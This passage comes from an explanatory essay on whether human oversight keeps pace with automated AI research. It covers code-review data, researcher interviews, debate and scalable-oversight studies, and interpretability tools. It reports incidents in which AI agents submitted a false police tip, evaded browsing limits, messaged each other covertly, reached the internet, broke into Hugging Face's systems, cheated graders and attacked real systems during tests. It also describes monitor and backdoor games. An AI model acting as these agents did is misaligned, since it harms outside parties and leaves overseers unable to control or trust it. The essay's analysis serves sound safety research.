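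The researchers counted a change as reviewed if at least one person other than its author formally reviewed it within eight weeks. For reviewed changes, they also divided the number of comments people left on particular lines by the number of lines added or deleted. To find AI-written changes, they looked for signatures that coding agents leave in the record, the names of known agent accounts, and standard labels that some tools add. They found AI in 17% of proposed changes by the second quarter of 2026. The true share must be higher, since some tools leave no trace and a common way of merging code erases the evidence.

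The table gives the main results, excluding accounts that submit very large numbers of changes. The middle two rows are calculated from the study's monthly totals.

| | Early 2024 | June 2026, no AI detected | June 2026, AI detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted changes that a person reviewed | 77% | 79% | 71% |
| Average lines in a reviewed change | 366 | 603 | 772 |
| Human comments per reviewed change | 1.45 | 1.10 | 1.11 |
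| Human comments per thousand lines | 3.96 | 1.82 | 1.44 |

People consistently reviewed close to 80% of changes without detected AI use. But comments per thousand lines fell to 46% of the early-2024 level, and for changes with detected AI use they fell to 36%. Bodkin and colleagues read this as a sign that reviewers are paying less attention.

Larger changes account for roughly two-thirds of the decline. Between early 2024 and June 2026, the average reviewed change without detected AI use grew by about 65%, while the number of comments on it fell by about a quarter. AI-assisted changes were longer than others, but people left as many comments on each one, so there is no sign here that they approve AI work without checking it.

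Longer changes may not need proportionately more discussion. The line counts include generated files and code copied from other projects, which reviewers reasonably skip. Better code would also attract fewer comments, and automated reviewers may now catch simple mistakes before a person looks. Some discussion may have moved into review summaries, which the study did not count, or into private conversations with agents. A reviewer can also read every line carefully and leave no comment.

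A change in the mix of projects explains less of the decline. In the 332 repositories that were active in every quarter, comments per thousand lines fell to 52% of the earlier level for changes without detected AI use and to 36% for changes with detected AI use, much as in the full sample.

Bodkin and colleagues cite a 2014 study by McIntosh and colleagues, which found that participation in code review predicts how many defects appear after release. If reviewers now discuss each line half as much, some loss of quality would not be surprising. However, Bodkin and colleagues did not count defects, so their study cannot show whether more of them are getting through.

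Across all the projects, people left about twice as many comments in June 2026 as in an average month of early 2024, on almost five times as much reviewed code. The number of active repositories also grew, so this does not mean that individual reviewers worked twice as hard. But the totals fit the third premise well, since human review grew much more slowly than the code.

The accounts left out of the table are more concerning. Bodkin and colleagues found 42 of these "fleet operators", which they define as accounts with 300 or more changes accepted in any one quarter. People reviewed about half of these accounts' changes in early 2024 and 20% in June 2026, while the accounts' share of all accepted changes rose from about 5% to 15%. With these changes included, the share of all accepted changes that a person reviewed fell from 76% to 68%.

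That decline comes from repositories that became active later. In the 332 repositories active throughout, the overall share rose slightly, from 76% to 78%. Established projects seem to have kept their review habits, while newer ones accept more work that nobody else has read. Frontier laboratories could resemble either group, because they have more at stake than a new open-source project but also more agents and stronger reasons to hurry.

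### What would widen or narrow the oversight gap

The oversight gap is the shortfall between needed and actual oversight. More code per reviewer widens it only if the code needs reviewing. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* analyses this gap and treats oversight as requiring both understanding the research and using that understanding to control it. An organisation's capacity for oversight is separate from the oversight it actually carries out, because a company may have enough experts and good monitoring tools but decide that using them would cost too much.

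Automation could narrow the gap in several ways:

- Agents could take over routine coding and experiments, leaving researchers more time to check results.
- Agents leave detailed logs of what they did, so their work can be easier to audit than a person's.
- Developers can monitor agents continuously, which human employees would not accept.
- Automated research could produce better and cheaper tools for oversight.
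- More capable systems could make fewer errors than people, which would reduce the amount of oversight needed.

These are serious possibilities, and a laboratory could already make the first one happen. But a researcher who saves four hours may use them to start more experiments, which adds to the work that needs checking. The growth in experiments at OpenAI suggests that researchers use at least some of the saved time this way.

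Automation could also widen the gap between the review that AI research needs and the review people can provide, as agents produce more work and people lose practice. If models improve faster, a single decision to train the next one may carry more risk. Companies might employ fewer researchers, leaving fewer people to do the checking, and those who remain might have to decide in a hurry.

The paper proposes 14 measurements, one of which would track the gap directly. A company would record how much oversight each piece of AI-generated work received and count how many pieces later turned out to have defects. Suppose 1% of closely reviewed experiments and 5% of lightly reviewed ones were faulty. If the share of lightly reviewed experiments rose from 20% to 60%, the overall defect rate would rise from 1.8% to 3.4%, even if neither the agents nor the reviewers had become worse.

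Such a comparison would need care, because people tend to look hardest at work they already suspect, and it would count only the defects that somebody eventually found. It would still be far more informative than lines of code or hours of agent time. Neither Anthropic's June essay nor OpenAI's September report includes anything like it. According to the paper, it would probably take more effort than the other measures of oversight recommended there for companies. An easier first step would be to record how researchers divide their time, which would at least show whether hours spent checking work are rising along with the amount of work.

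Another proposal is to tell an AI system to sabotage experiments in a copy of the company's research environment and measure how often the oversight system catches the sabotage. That would test defences against scheming, but the company would also have to plant ordinary errors to test its defences against honest mistakes.

### Interviews with 25 researchers

Researchers who build these systems can describe pressures that do not appear in company figures. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 of them in August and September 2025, for 40 to 60 minutes each. Seven worked at frontier AI companies, four used to, nine were academics, and the others came from elsewhere in industry or from nonprofits.

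Later accounts of the study give different numbers for how many participants were worried. According to the study's abstract, 20 participants identified the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. Field (2026) repeats that number in *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor*. Bodkin and colleagues give 14. They used a chart in the paper that sorts all 25 participants by whether they saw minimal concern, a serious risk or the primary AI risk, and counted everyone in the two higher categories.

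The figures of 20 and 14 are hard to reconcile, since anyone who thinks a risk is among the most severe should also consider it serious. The paper does not explain how the researchers arrived at 20. The 14 is easier to trace, but it depends on Claude, which classified each participant from an anonymised transcript for the chart. The discrepancy may come from two different ways of reading the interviews.

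More directly relevant to oversight, Field found what the study calls adaptation lag in 17 of the 25 transcripts. This is the fear that AI development would outpace people's ability to understand or control it. One professor expected people to become the bottleneck once AI could run whole research cycles, and predicted that "the companies will try to remove the humans, by all means". A scientist at a frontier company made a similar prediction in more hopeful terms, arguing that human time will stop limiting progress once models can evaluate their own answers. Both were describing the pressure behind the fourth premise, that developers let work proceed without proper review.

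Participants in 16 transcripts also doubted that growth would be explosive, often because they expected computing power or data to run short. At least eight people must therefore have raised both points, which are consistent because reviewers can fall behind even without explosive growth.

The study's numbers are weak evidence of what AI researchers in general think. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, many of whom they found through papers and workshops on self-improving AI or through personal recommendations, and those who accepted may have been unusually interested in the subject. Field identified the themes alone, with no second person to check his reading, and participants who mentioned a fear did not necessarily expect it to come true. The study is better evidence of why researchers disagree than of how many hold each view.

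The main division was between participants at companies and those at universities. Of the 21 participants who gave a clear view, 12 thought that existing trends would continue until AI could match human AI researchers, including most of those at frontier companies. Academics more often expected major obstacles, such as a lack of creativity or an inability to tell good ideas from bad ones. People at the companies said they had seen earlier objections fail repeatedly. Sceptics replied that people who already believe in rapid progress choose to work at these companies, and that the companies have an incentive to impress investors. Both arguments are reasonable, but neither settles who is right.

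Progress since the interviews has been closer to what those who expected fast progress predicted. More than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies have signed a statement that their companies could be close to automating AI research. One participant at a frontier company had suggested watching for models that could complete 40-hour tasks, and thought this might take another five doublings. METR's November estimate was up to 27 hours. It used a newer set of tasks, so it is not strictly comparable, but at the current doubling time, going from 27 to 40 hours would take about two months.

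## Cases in which errors or understanding lagged behind the work

Figures on agent time and code review show how much work there is to check. Incident reports show more about the errors themselves, because a company investigating a mistake has to work out when it began, who noticed it and how much it can undo.

### A false police tip and other actions on real websites

Anthropic had set Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. Late on 18 July 2026, the model filled in a Philadelphia police web form for tips about unsolved murders, falsely claiming, "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area." According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), Anthropic discovered the tip 72 days later, on 28 September, and told the police on 7 October. The police, who had not known about the tip,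 called the delay "unacceptable".

The tip seems to have done no harm, but Anthropic's oversight deserves no credit for that. When the police checked their records, they found that the tip had been marked as spam and had never reached an investigator. They did not explain why it was marked as spam.

Anthropic's instructions barred the model from buying anything, opening or logging in to accounts, typing in personal information and making destructive submissions. Through an ordinary oversight, they did not rule out submitting forms. A reviewer would probably have found these instructions sensible, and the session log would have looked like that of a completed task.

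Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes other cases in which Claude models ran commands on a server they should have left alone, obtained data that required a token or a fee, and evaded limits in their own browsing tool. Some of the websites involved belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police*, adds that agents filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a State Department form and that the department processed none of them. Anthropic judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact" and has since turned off live internet access for its internal tests.

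The company attributes most of these actions to what it calls persistence, which Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) describes as working around a restriction, instead of stopping, when Claude cannot complete a task. This is a fault in the model, but it is very different from seeking power. The false tip is closer to the errors in the five-premise argument, because the model's instructions did not forbid sending it.

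### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

A much more serious case began in May 2026, when OpenAI was training several research models that it did not intend to release. Agents that were supposed to work separately and offline found ways to exchange messages and reach the internet. In July, during tests of their hacking ability, agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the sequence:

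| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During a training run, an agent leaves the first message for other agents |
| Late May | A team at OpenAI notices an agent using the messages, and forbidden internet access |
| 4–5 July | Heavy agent activity causes an outage, and security staff open an incident |
| 8 July | OpenAI has rebuilt the affected service, but agents are exchanging messages again |
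| 11 July | Agents run commands on Hugging Face's servers |
| 16 July | Hugging Face publicly discloses an intrusion |
| 19 July | A security alert at OpenAI starts a wider investigation |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion |

The alert came 68 days after the first message and about seven weeks after staff first saw signs of trouble. Hugging Face had already found the intrusion itself, but it said in its disclosure that it did not yet know which language model was responsible, as the programmer Simon Willison notes.

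After the outage, security staff closed the weakness they knew about, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service, which also erased the agents' messages. The leaders of the response did not know about the message board or what it meant, so the tests resumed. Much like Wiener's operator of a fast machine, people had the power to stop the agents and used some of it, but they did not understand the situation.

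Speed explains only part of this failure. The team that saw the messages in May had plenty of time to tell the people who handled the outage in July, and a slower research programme with the same poor communication might have made the same mistake. But once the agents were back in contact, they took only about four days to gain wide access to Hugging Face's systems. An organisation that reviews its tests once a week could easily have missed that whole period.

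OpenAI also had automated monitors that might have caught the agents. It was already using them to read models' chains of thought in many training runs and in most of its staff's work with coding agents, but not in these tests. The company estimates that its current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI used the incident to make its monitors better at recognising this kind of behaviour.

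OpenAI could reverse only some of the effects. It cut off the agents' access, isolated the weights of the main model involved and delayed other training. It found no effect on its customers' data. But the agents had obtained some private data from Hugging Face. They had also copied private test material into a public dataset, and deleting it from there would not remove any copies other people had made.

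The incident only partly supports the argument that people could lose control of AI that has no dangerous disposition. The agents broke rules to pass their tests, and some wrote in their reasoning that their actions were probably unauthorised. Others saw the message board and refused to take part. Misaligned behaviour caused the damage, which had time to grow because of an ordinary failure to pass on a warning.

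### Mistakes in training and testing that lasted

OpenAI discovered only in retrospect that part of the problem had developed during training. In one training run that contributed to the main model, agents increasingly cheated in complicated ways, such as looking for hidden files or the code used to grade them, and training then reinforced this behaviour. Unauthorised communication between agents also became more common during a run that contributed to the model. OpenAI believes this communication arose because the agents had been legitimately trained to work together and did so even when they were supposed to work alone.

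This resembles the flawed honesty test in the earlier example, where training strengthened a habit that the score did not reveal. The training records already contained evidence that the habits were growing, but OpenAI understood its importance only after the model had caused an incident. The case covers one model, so it does not show the habits passing down through several generations of models.

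The tests were also flawed, because 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved correctly by any OpenAI model, and some may have had no known solution. These tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages during the Hugging Face incident. The agents rarely gave up, and some took more risks the longer they worked. Many had already found the answer by cheating but wrongly believed that the grader would also check how they had got it, so they spent days on further intrusions that could not raise their scores.

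After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic examined about 141,000 runs of its own cybersecurity tests. It found that three of its models had compromised the real systems of three organisations, as Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported on 30 July. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had left the test environment connected to the internet. The models had been wrongly told in their instructions that they were in a simulation with no internet access.

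The search had missed a group of transcripts, which Anthropic noticed in August while preparing material to share with METR. They contained a fourth incident, from January. It involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The other three involved Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal research model. The same kind of configuration mistake had therefore gone unnoticed in tests of four models over several months.

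The mistake would have mattered less if the models had acted on the signs that the systems were real. People had given the models a false description of their situation, and the models were too ready to believe it. Anthropic found that the models tended to dismiss or misread evidence that they were on the real internet, and that they were willing to cause harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

The January incident took about seven months to find, compared with the two months assumed in the exposure formula. If a model generation took 12 months at the old pace and research sped up tenfold, seven months would cover almost six generations. The comparison is loose because nobody bases further research on a break-in. It fits the configuration mistake better, since developers reuse test environments from one model to the next.

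Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. At one minute each, a person would need about 77 years of full-time work to read them. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. AI made possible a check that people could not have done alone, but people began the search only because another company had announced a problem.

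### Understanding hundreds of new proofs

In mathematics, people may fail to keep up even with work that is entirely correct. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, reporting solutions or progress on 372 problems. It had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported that OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day over a sign error.

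The correction was quick by scientific standards. A sign error can invalidate a proof, but another mathematician can point to the line where it occurs, and the company can withdraw the paper before much depends on it. Three withdrawals out of 722 is about 0.4%.

That percentage is not an error rate for the whole collection, because nobody could have read it all carefully in a day. At three working days per manuscript, one specialist would need about nine years to read them all, and a hundred specialists would need about a month. Mathematics has enough specialists to do this, but they have other work, and most of the problems will interest only a few of them. Mathematicians advising OpenAI called the release "the beginning, not the completion" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI maths release*).

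People can safely use a theorem without understanding its proof, provided the proof is correct. Relying on results without understanding them is less safe in alignment research. If a training method makes one model honest and nobody knows why, researchers have little basis for expecting it to work on the next model.

When a theorem depends on an unproved conjecture, mathematicians normally list the conjecture among the theorem's conditions. If somebody later disproves the conjecture, other researchers can tell which results to recheck. A safety assessment would be much easier to repair if all its studies listed their assumptions this way than if reviewers had to discover them after something went wrong.

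### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Financial firms automated high-speed work long before AI laboratories did. On 1 August 2012, a software fault at Knight Capital, then one of the largest traders of US shares, cost the firm more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. The US Securities and Exchange Commission described the causes in a 2013 order against the company.

Knight had installed new trading code on only seven of eight servers because a technician overlooked the eighth. On that server, incoming orders activated an old program that the firm had stopped using in 2003. The program was supposed to stop sending orders once it had filled a customer's request, but in 2005 Knight had moved the code that tracked how much had been filled and had not retested the program. The faulty server turned 212 customer orders into more than four million trades.

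Before the market opened, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails that referred to the error. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them. When staff tried to fix the problem, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which made the old program run there too. Most of the trades stood, and Knight survived only because outside investors rescued it.

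The comparison with AI research holds well in some respects. The fault went unnoticed for seven years because nothing had exposed it. People received warnings but did not recognise what they meant, much like the early signs at OpenAI. When they intervened, they misunderstood the cause and made matters worse, so having the means to act was not enough.

The comparison holds less well for finding the error. Knight was losing about $10 million a minute, which its staff could not have mistaken for success, whereas an alignment error may leave every score looking good. A trading firm can also set an automatic limit on its losses or holdings, which will halt a faulty program even if nobody understands the fault. The commission criticised Knight for inadequate controls of this kind. Developers have no equally reliable measure of misalignment on which to base such a limit. Knight's program also did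 not help to design its replacement, so the case offers no evidence about errors that pass from one model generation to the next.

### Errors that nobody has found

These cases include only errors that somebody noticed, so their average delay would underestimate how long errors typically last. An error made in January and still undiscovered in December would already have lasted longer than any of the AI incidents described here, but it could not appear in a case report. Companies also choose what to investigate and how much to publish, so a yearly increase in reports may mean that models are behaving worse or that developers are investigating more.

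A method that ecologists use to count animals, called capture–recapture, can give a rough estimate of what is missing. Two teams search the same material separately. If they find n₁ and n₂ errors, with m in common, the estimated total is

n₁ × n₂ ÷ m.

Suppose one team finds 20 errors and the other finds 15, including 10 that the first team also found. The estimated total is 30. Together the teams have found 25, so about five remain.

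The estimate depends on the searches being independent. If both teams tend to miss the same errors, their lists will overlap too much and the estimated total will be too low. For Anthropic's searches, the formula gives a total of four incidents, with none left to find, because the first search found three, the wider one found four, and three were in both. But both searches relied on AI agents, and Anthropic already knew about all four incidents when it ran the second. Both lists could be missing incidents of a kind that Claude does not recognise as a problem.

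A search by people using different methods would be more informative. Anthropic has agreed to an outside investigation by METR, initially for eight weeks, and intends to give it as much time as it considers necessary. If METR found serious incidents that were not on Anthropic's list, the overlap between the two lists would give a better estimate of how many incidents both had missed.

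## Whether AI can help people understand AI research

AI let Anthropic search 481 million transcripts. If AI can also help people follow experiments, test arguments and find mistakes, human review might keep pace with automated research. That would weaken the third premise, that review does not speed up as much as research.

Reviewers would need less time to examine a result if AI helped them check it faster. Suppose research speeds up tenfold, so that reviewers who used to have 20 days to examine a result now have two. If AI lets them do ten times as much useful checking in a day, they can still examine the result as thoroughly as before.

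*Measuring AI R&D Automation* compares AI tools for oversight to high-level programming languages. Programmers once wrote in assembly language, which is close to the instructions a processor follows. They now write in languages that hide those instructions, and build much more complex programs that still behave roughly as intended. They control the machine without knowing in detail how it works. The comparison is encouraging, but programmers can rely on compilers, the programs that translate their code into processor instructions. Engineers wrote the rules a compiler follows, and its mistakes are rare. An AI model that explains research follows no such rules, so people need separate evidence that its explanations are reliable.

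Matching a tenfold speed-up would also be hard, because Amdahl's law applies to review too. If AI made 80% of review work fifty times faster, but the other 20% was human judgment that took as long as before, review as a whole would be only 4.6 times faster. How much a method helps therefore depends largely on what people still have to judge.

AI agents could also do research on oversight, but a large effort might not be enough. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) gives a mathematical example in which a developer moves more and more AI labour from capability research to oversight research, just fast enough to prevent runaway growth. By the time capability has grown 10,000-fold, 99% of the labour goes into oversight, yet oversight has improved only about 140-fold. The example assumes that oversight research quickly becomes harder as it advances, and researchers would have to measure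 whether it does.

### AI reviewers and critics

In the simplest kind of help, a model reads a piece of work and lists possible faults. A person then decides which faults are real, which is usually easier than finding them. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on a related problem in oversight, lists this kind of self-critique among the established proposals and credits it to 2022 work by Saunders and colleagues.

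Anthropic looked back at past incidents on claude.ai, its public website, and found that its automated code reviewer would have caught roughly a third of the bugs responsible before they reached users. Skilled engineers had missed those bugs, so the reviewer would have added to what people already catch.

The reviewer would still have missed about two-thirds of the bugs. In the earlier example with the exposure formula, a tenfold speed-up raised the average number of unnoticed errors people were working with at a time from one to ten. Catching a third of the errors at the start would reduce the ten to just under seven. Anthropic does not report how many false alarms the reviewer would have raised. If there were many, dismissing them would take up much of the time people saved.

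A retrospective test also needs a list of known bugs. For a website, user complaints help provide one. Mistakes about alignment are seldom discovered this way, so a laboratory would find it much harder to measure what share of them its AI reviewer misses. Until it knows that share, a lack of warnings from the reviewer is weak evidence that the work is sound.

### Debate and breaking questions into parts

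A critic gives reviewers one side of the case. In debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two equally capable AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a person or a weaker model decides between them. The hope is that each debater will expose the other's false claims, so the judge only has to settle the point they disagree on.

Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI adviser argues for one answer and the judge can question it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position as the judge. In earlier experiments with human advisers, the advisers caused many of the judges' mistakes by obscuring the relevant evidence.

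In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) report the newest large trial with human judges. They wrote pairs of true and false statements about ten aspects of each of ten little-known scientific and technological developments. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then debated each pair, with three turns each and at most 100 words per turn. The five experiments included 507 people who were not experts in these subjects. In the basic version, each person chose a statement, read one debate and chose again.

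Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028). With a single adviser, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which is no real change. Comparing these changes somewhat overstates the benefit of debate, because its judges happened to start below 50% and had more room to improve. The final scores were only about nine points apart, and guessing between two statements would give 50% accuracy. A weighted vote among several judges did better, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

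The results for AI judges were mixed. In one setting, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance. These mixed results are a problem for the reply, because a laboratory with thousands of results to check would want AI systems to judge most of the debates. Adding more AI judges did not significantly improve accuracy. When similar judges deliberated together, those in the minority gave in more often when they were right than when they were wrong. Diverse panels showed the reverse, which is a good reason not to fill a panel with copies of one model.

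In earlier studies described by Carro and colleagues, debate helped judges when the debaters could read a text that the judges could not see. Without such an advantage, debate did not consistently beat asking the judge directly. In a 2026 study by Elasky and colleagues, debate helped only when the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. Agents that have run an experiment know more about it than a reviewer does, so debate could bring out details that a report does not fully explain.

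Debate is less likely to expose something neither debater knows. Suppose two copies of a model argue about whether its successor is honest, and both accept the flawed honesty test from the earlier example. They may argue at length about what the scores mean without questioning the test. The judge might reasonably take their vigorous argument as a sign that they had examined every assumption.

Developers can also use debate in training, by rewarding the debater that convinces the judge. Carro and colleagues review two other 2026 studies of this method, whose results differ. Wells and colleagues found that it improved accuracy in mathematical reasoning, but that the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses. Kenton and colleagues found that it led to less reward hacking than ordinary training on AI feedback.

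The other form of scalable oversight breaks a difficult question into smaller ones. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of asking how relevant an experiment on a deliberately flawed model is to the model a developer wants to use. A reviewer can consider this without reading the whole safety assessment, but experts may still disagree about the answer, and one bad answer could invalidate every conclusion that depends on it. The method is useful if people judge the smaller questions better than the original one. Nobody knows how often they do in alignment research, and reviewers would still face the problem of combining correlated answers.

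### When the system is much stronger than its overseer

Any of these methods might work with today's models and fail with much more capable ones. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to measure this with games between an AI overseer and an AI opponent. They rated the models on the Elo scale from chess, where a player rated 400 points above another should win ten games out of eleven.

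The researchers had many pairs of models play against each other and fitted curves relating skill at each game to general ability. They then used the curves to calculate how often oversight would succeed against an opponent whose general rating was 400 points higher.

| Game | The overseer's task | Calculated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which debater is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Work out which player is secretly an enemy | 13.5% |
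| Backdoor code | Spot a fault planted in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI system escaping from a fictional company | 9.4% |

All four rates fall further as the opponent becomes stronger. Debate's advantage may come partly from the design of the game, since a judge who guessed between two debaters would be right about half the time. In debate, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters did not fool them more often. In the coding game, greater ability helped the attacker more than the overseer, mainly because stronger models were more likely to write a working backdoor.

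Engels and colleagues also examined chains of oversight, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. The plan to have Agent N help assess Agent N+1 has this form. Smaller steps make each check easier, but every check has to succeed. Suppose the oversight game favours neither side and skill at it rises point for point with general ability. An overseer facing a 400-point gap would succeed 9% of the time. Adding one model in between would create two gaps of 200 points, each with a 24% chance of success, so both checks would succeed only 6% of the time. If the game instead favoured overseers by 400 points, the extra step would raise the overall chance from 50% to 58%. Developers would therefore need to find checks that favour the overseer before relying on small steps.

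These percentages are not forecasts for the review of AI research. The overseers were AI models from about the time of GPT-4o, whereas human reviewers can run new experiments and consult outside evidence. The opponents were also trying to win, while models that do not scheme would not try to hide their mistakes, so the rates may well be too low for research by such models. But training on human approval can remove the mistakes that reviewers catch and leave the ones they miss, even if no model intends this, so the two cases differ less than they first appear to.

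### Summaries and condensed collections of research

Most reviewers will rely on summaries of automated research. Whoever writes a summary decides what to leave out, and readers cannot judge that choice without going back to the original. In Epoch's trial, for example, the models' reports left out or played down the repeated training runs. Bowkis and colleagues suggest requiring agents to point out the important decisions in their work. This would help reviewers know where to look, but it would not help when an agent had not recognised that a decision was important.

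A more ambitious proposed method is called compactification. An agent would periodically produce a few entirely new pieces of research designed to capture what a large collection of studies had taught, rather than summarising the collection. A second agent would see only the new pieces and try to predict the conclusions of the original studies. Better predictions would earn a higher score, and developers could train agents to raise that score.

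Having fewer studies to review could save a great deal of time. If a careful review takes three days, one person would need 3,000 working days to review a thousand studies but only 15 to review five. A smaller set would also contain fewer hidden connections between studies. This proposal has not yet been tested.

A high score would show that the five studies preserve the content of the thousand, but not that the content is true. If all thousand relied on the flawed honesty test, the best condensed version would reproduce that test's conclusions. The five studies might also be clear to the second agent but not to people. A developer could deal with this by having human researchers make some of the predictions, though that would be slower and provide much less training data. People would still have to decide whether the new studies were sound and whether the original studies had addressed the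 right questions.

### Computer-checked proof

People can rely on a machine-checked proof without trusting the mathematician or AI system that wrote it. The proof is written in a formal language, and a program such as Lean checks that every step follows from the axioms, definitions and earlier results. The core of the checker is small enough for experts to examine closely.

Machine-checked proof has a great advantage over AI critics and summaries. A critic may share the blind spots of the model it criticises, but a proof checker does not learn from the same data and is not affected by persuasive writing. It can also keep up with a large volume of work. A reviewer may need to read only a page of definitions and the final statement, even if the proof is hundreds of pages long.

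A proof checker cannot determine whether a theorem is the one people wanted proved. Suppose a model writes a program to sort a list and proves that the output is always in increasing order. A program that always returned an empty list would also satisfy the theorem. The reviewer has to notice that the theorem should also require the output to contain the same items as the input. This omission is easy to see in a short program, but a description of a large system can contain many like it.

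The same techniques work on software, and the website of Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* lists research reporting that language models are making formal verification feasible at a much larger scale. In an AI laboratory, a proof might establish that a test environment never sends data to an address outside an approved list. That would be useful, but the guarantee would apply only if engineers had connected the environment as described. A valid proof about the intended set-up would not have prevented the misunderstanding that left Anthropic's cybersecurity tests connected to the internet.

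Proof is less useful for the central judgments in a safety assessment, such as whether a model is honest. Researchers have no agreed formal definition of honesty to use in a theorem about a large language model. They can prove facts about the program that calculates an honesty score, but they need experiments and judgment to decide whether the score reflects honesty. If developers used proof wherever it applied, reviewers would at least have more time for that question.

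### Written reasoning and internal activity

Reviewers can also look at how a model reached its result. The AI Security Institute calls a system monitorable to the extent that people can tell what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. Its *Technical primer* (2026) lists mistakes as well as unauthorised actions among the things monitoring can detect.

The easiest evidence to read is the model's chain of thought. It can contain doubts, failed attempts and choices that the final report omits, as it did in Epoch's trial. But Korbak, Balesni and colleagues already warned in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) that monitoring the chain of thought missed some misbehaviour and that later changes in AI development might make it useless.

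Reading a model's written reasoning has become a less reliable way to check its work. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) draws on the AI Security Institute's tests of frontier models and reports that many of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports the same concern at Anthropic. A reviewer who finds no sign of doubt in a model's written reasoning now has less reason to conclude that the model had none.

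Researchers want to read a model's internal activity directly, but this is difficult because the activity at each moment is a long list of numbers with no obvious meaning. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "interpretability gap" for the difference between what models can do and what people understand about how they do it.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a promising tool for translating a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, into ordinary language. The tool uses two copies of the model being studied. The first copy turns a list of these numbers into a written description, and the second tries to reconstruct the numbers from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, so the description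 has to carry information about what was happening inside the model.

Anthropic used the tool to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing it. The descriptions revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so, and the researchers confirmed these findings with independent methods. On a benchmark where AI agents investigated a deliberately misaligned model, agents with the tool did better than those using the comparison methods.

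The training does not explicitly reward faithful descriptions, so the two copies could, in principle, settle on wording that works as a code between them but misleads a human reader. The descriptions became more informative during training in all three Claude models that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested. This is reassuring, but a reviewer still has to confirm an important description in some other way. According to Lindsey, Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, but the tools are not yet reliable enough to be the main defence.

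A complete explanation of how a large model works does not seem close. Lindsey's team has moved away from that aim towards work that could improve safety within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's interpretability team made a similar change a year earlier, as Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Partial tools can still help. They might reveal that an agent left its doubts about an experiment out of its report. But even a perfect translation of Agent 3's internal activity in the honesty example would show only its confidence.

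### When the helper is wrong

The main objection to using AI to understand AI research is that the helper may make the same mistakes as the AI researcher, since both may be the same model or models with similar training. Suppose a human reviewer and an AI reviewer each catch 60% of the errors in a report. If their misses are unrelated, together they miss only 16%. If they miss the same errors, they still miss 40%, and the AI's agreement makes the person more confident. Using a helper from another developer should reduce the overlap but does not remove assumptions the whole field shares.

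People may also stop checking a helper that is usually right. Suppose reviewers judge 80% of research conclusions correctly by themselves, then get a helper that is right 95% of the time and come to accept whatever it recommends. Their accuracy rises to 95%, but they become worse at overseeing the helper because they now accept all its mistakes, including some they would have caught by themselves.

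A laboratory might gladly accept that exchange for routine work, but it is much more dangerous when the remaining 5% share a cause and later models inherit them. Barez and colleagues also list false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the risks of interpretability research. Shen and Tamkin found a loss of skill among programmers. A similar loss among reviewers would make the problem worse over time, because they would become less able to notice when the helper had failed.

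Reviewers still have reason to use AI, because laboratories already produce so much research that the alternative to an imperfect AI check is often no check at all. The objection is to assuming that people understand the research well enough to remain in control once AI has checked and explained it.

### Telling understanding from confidence

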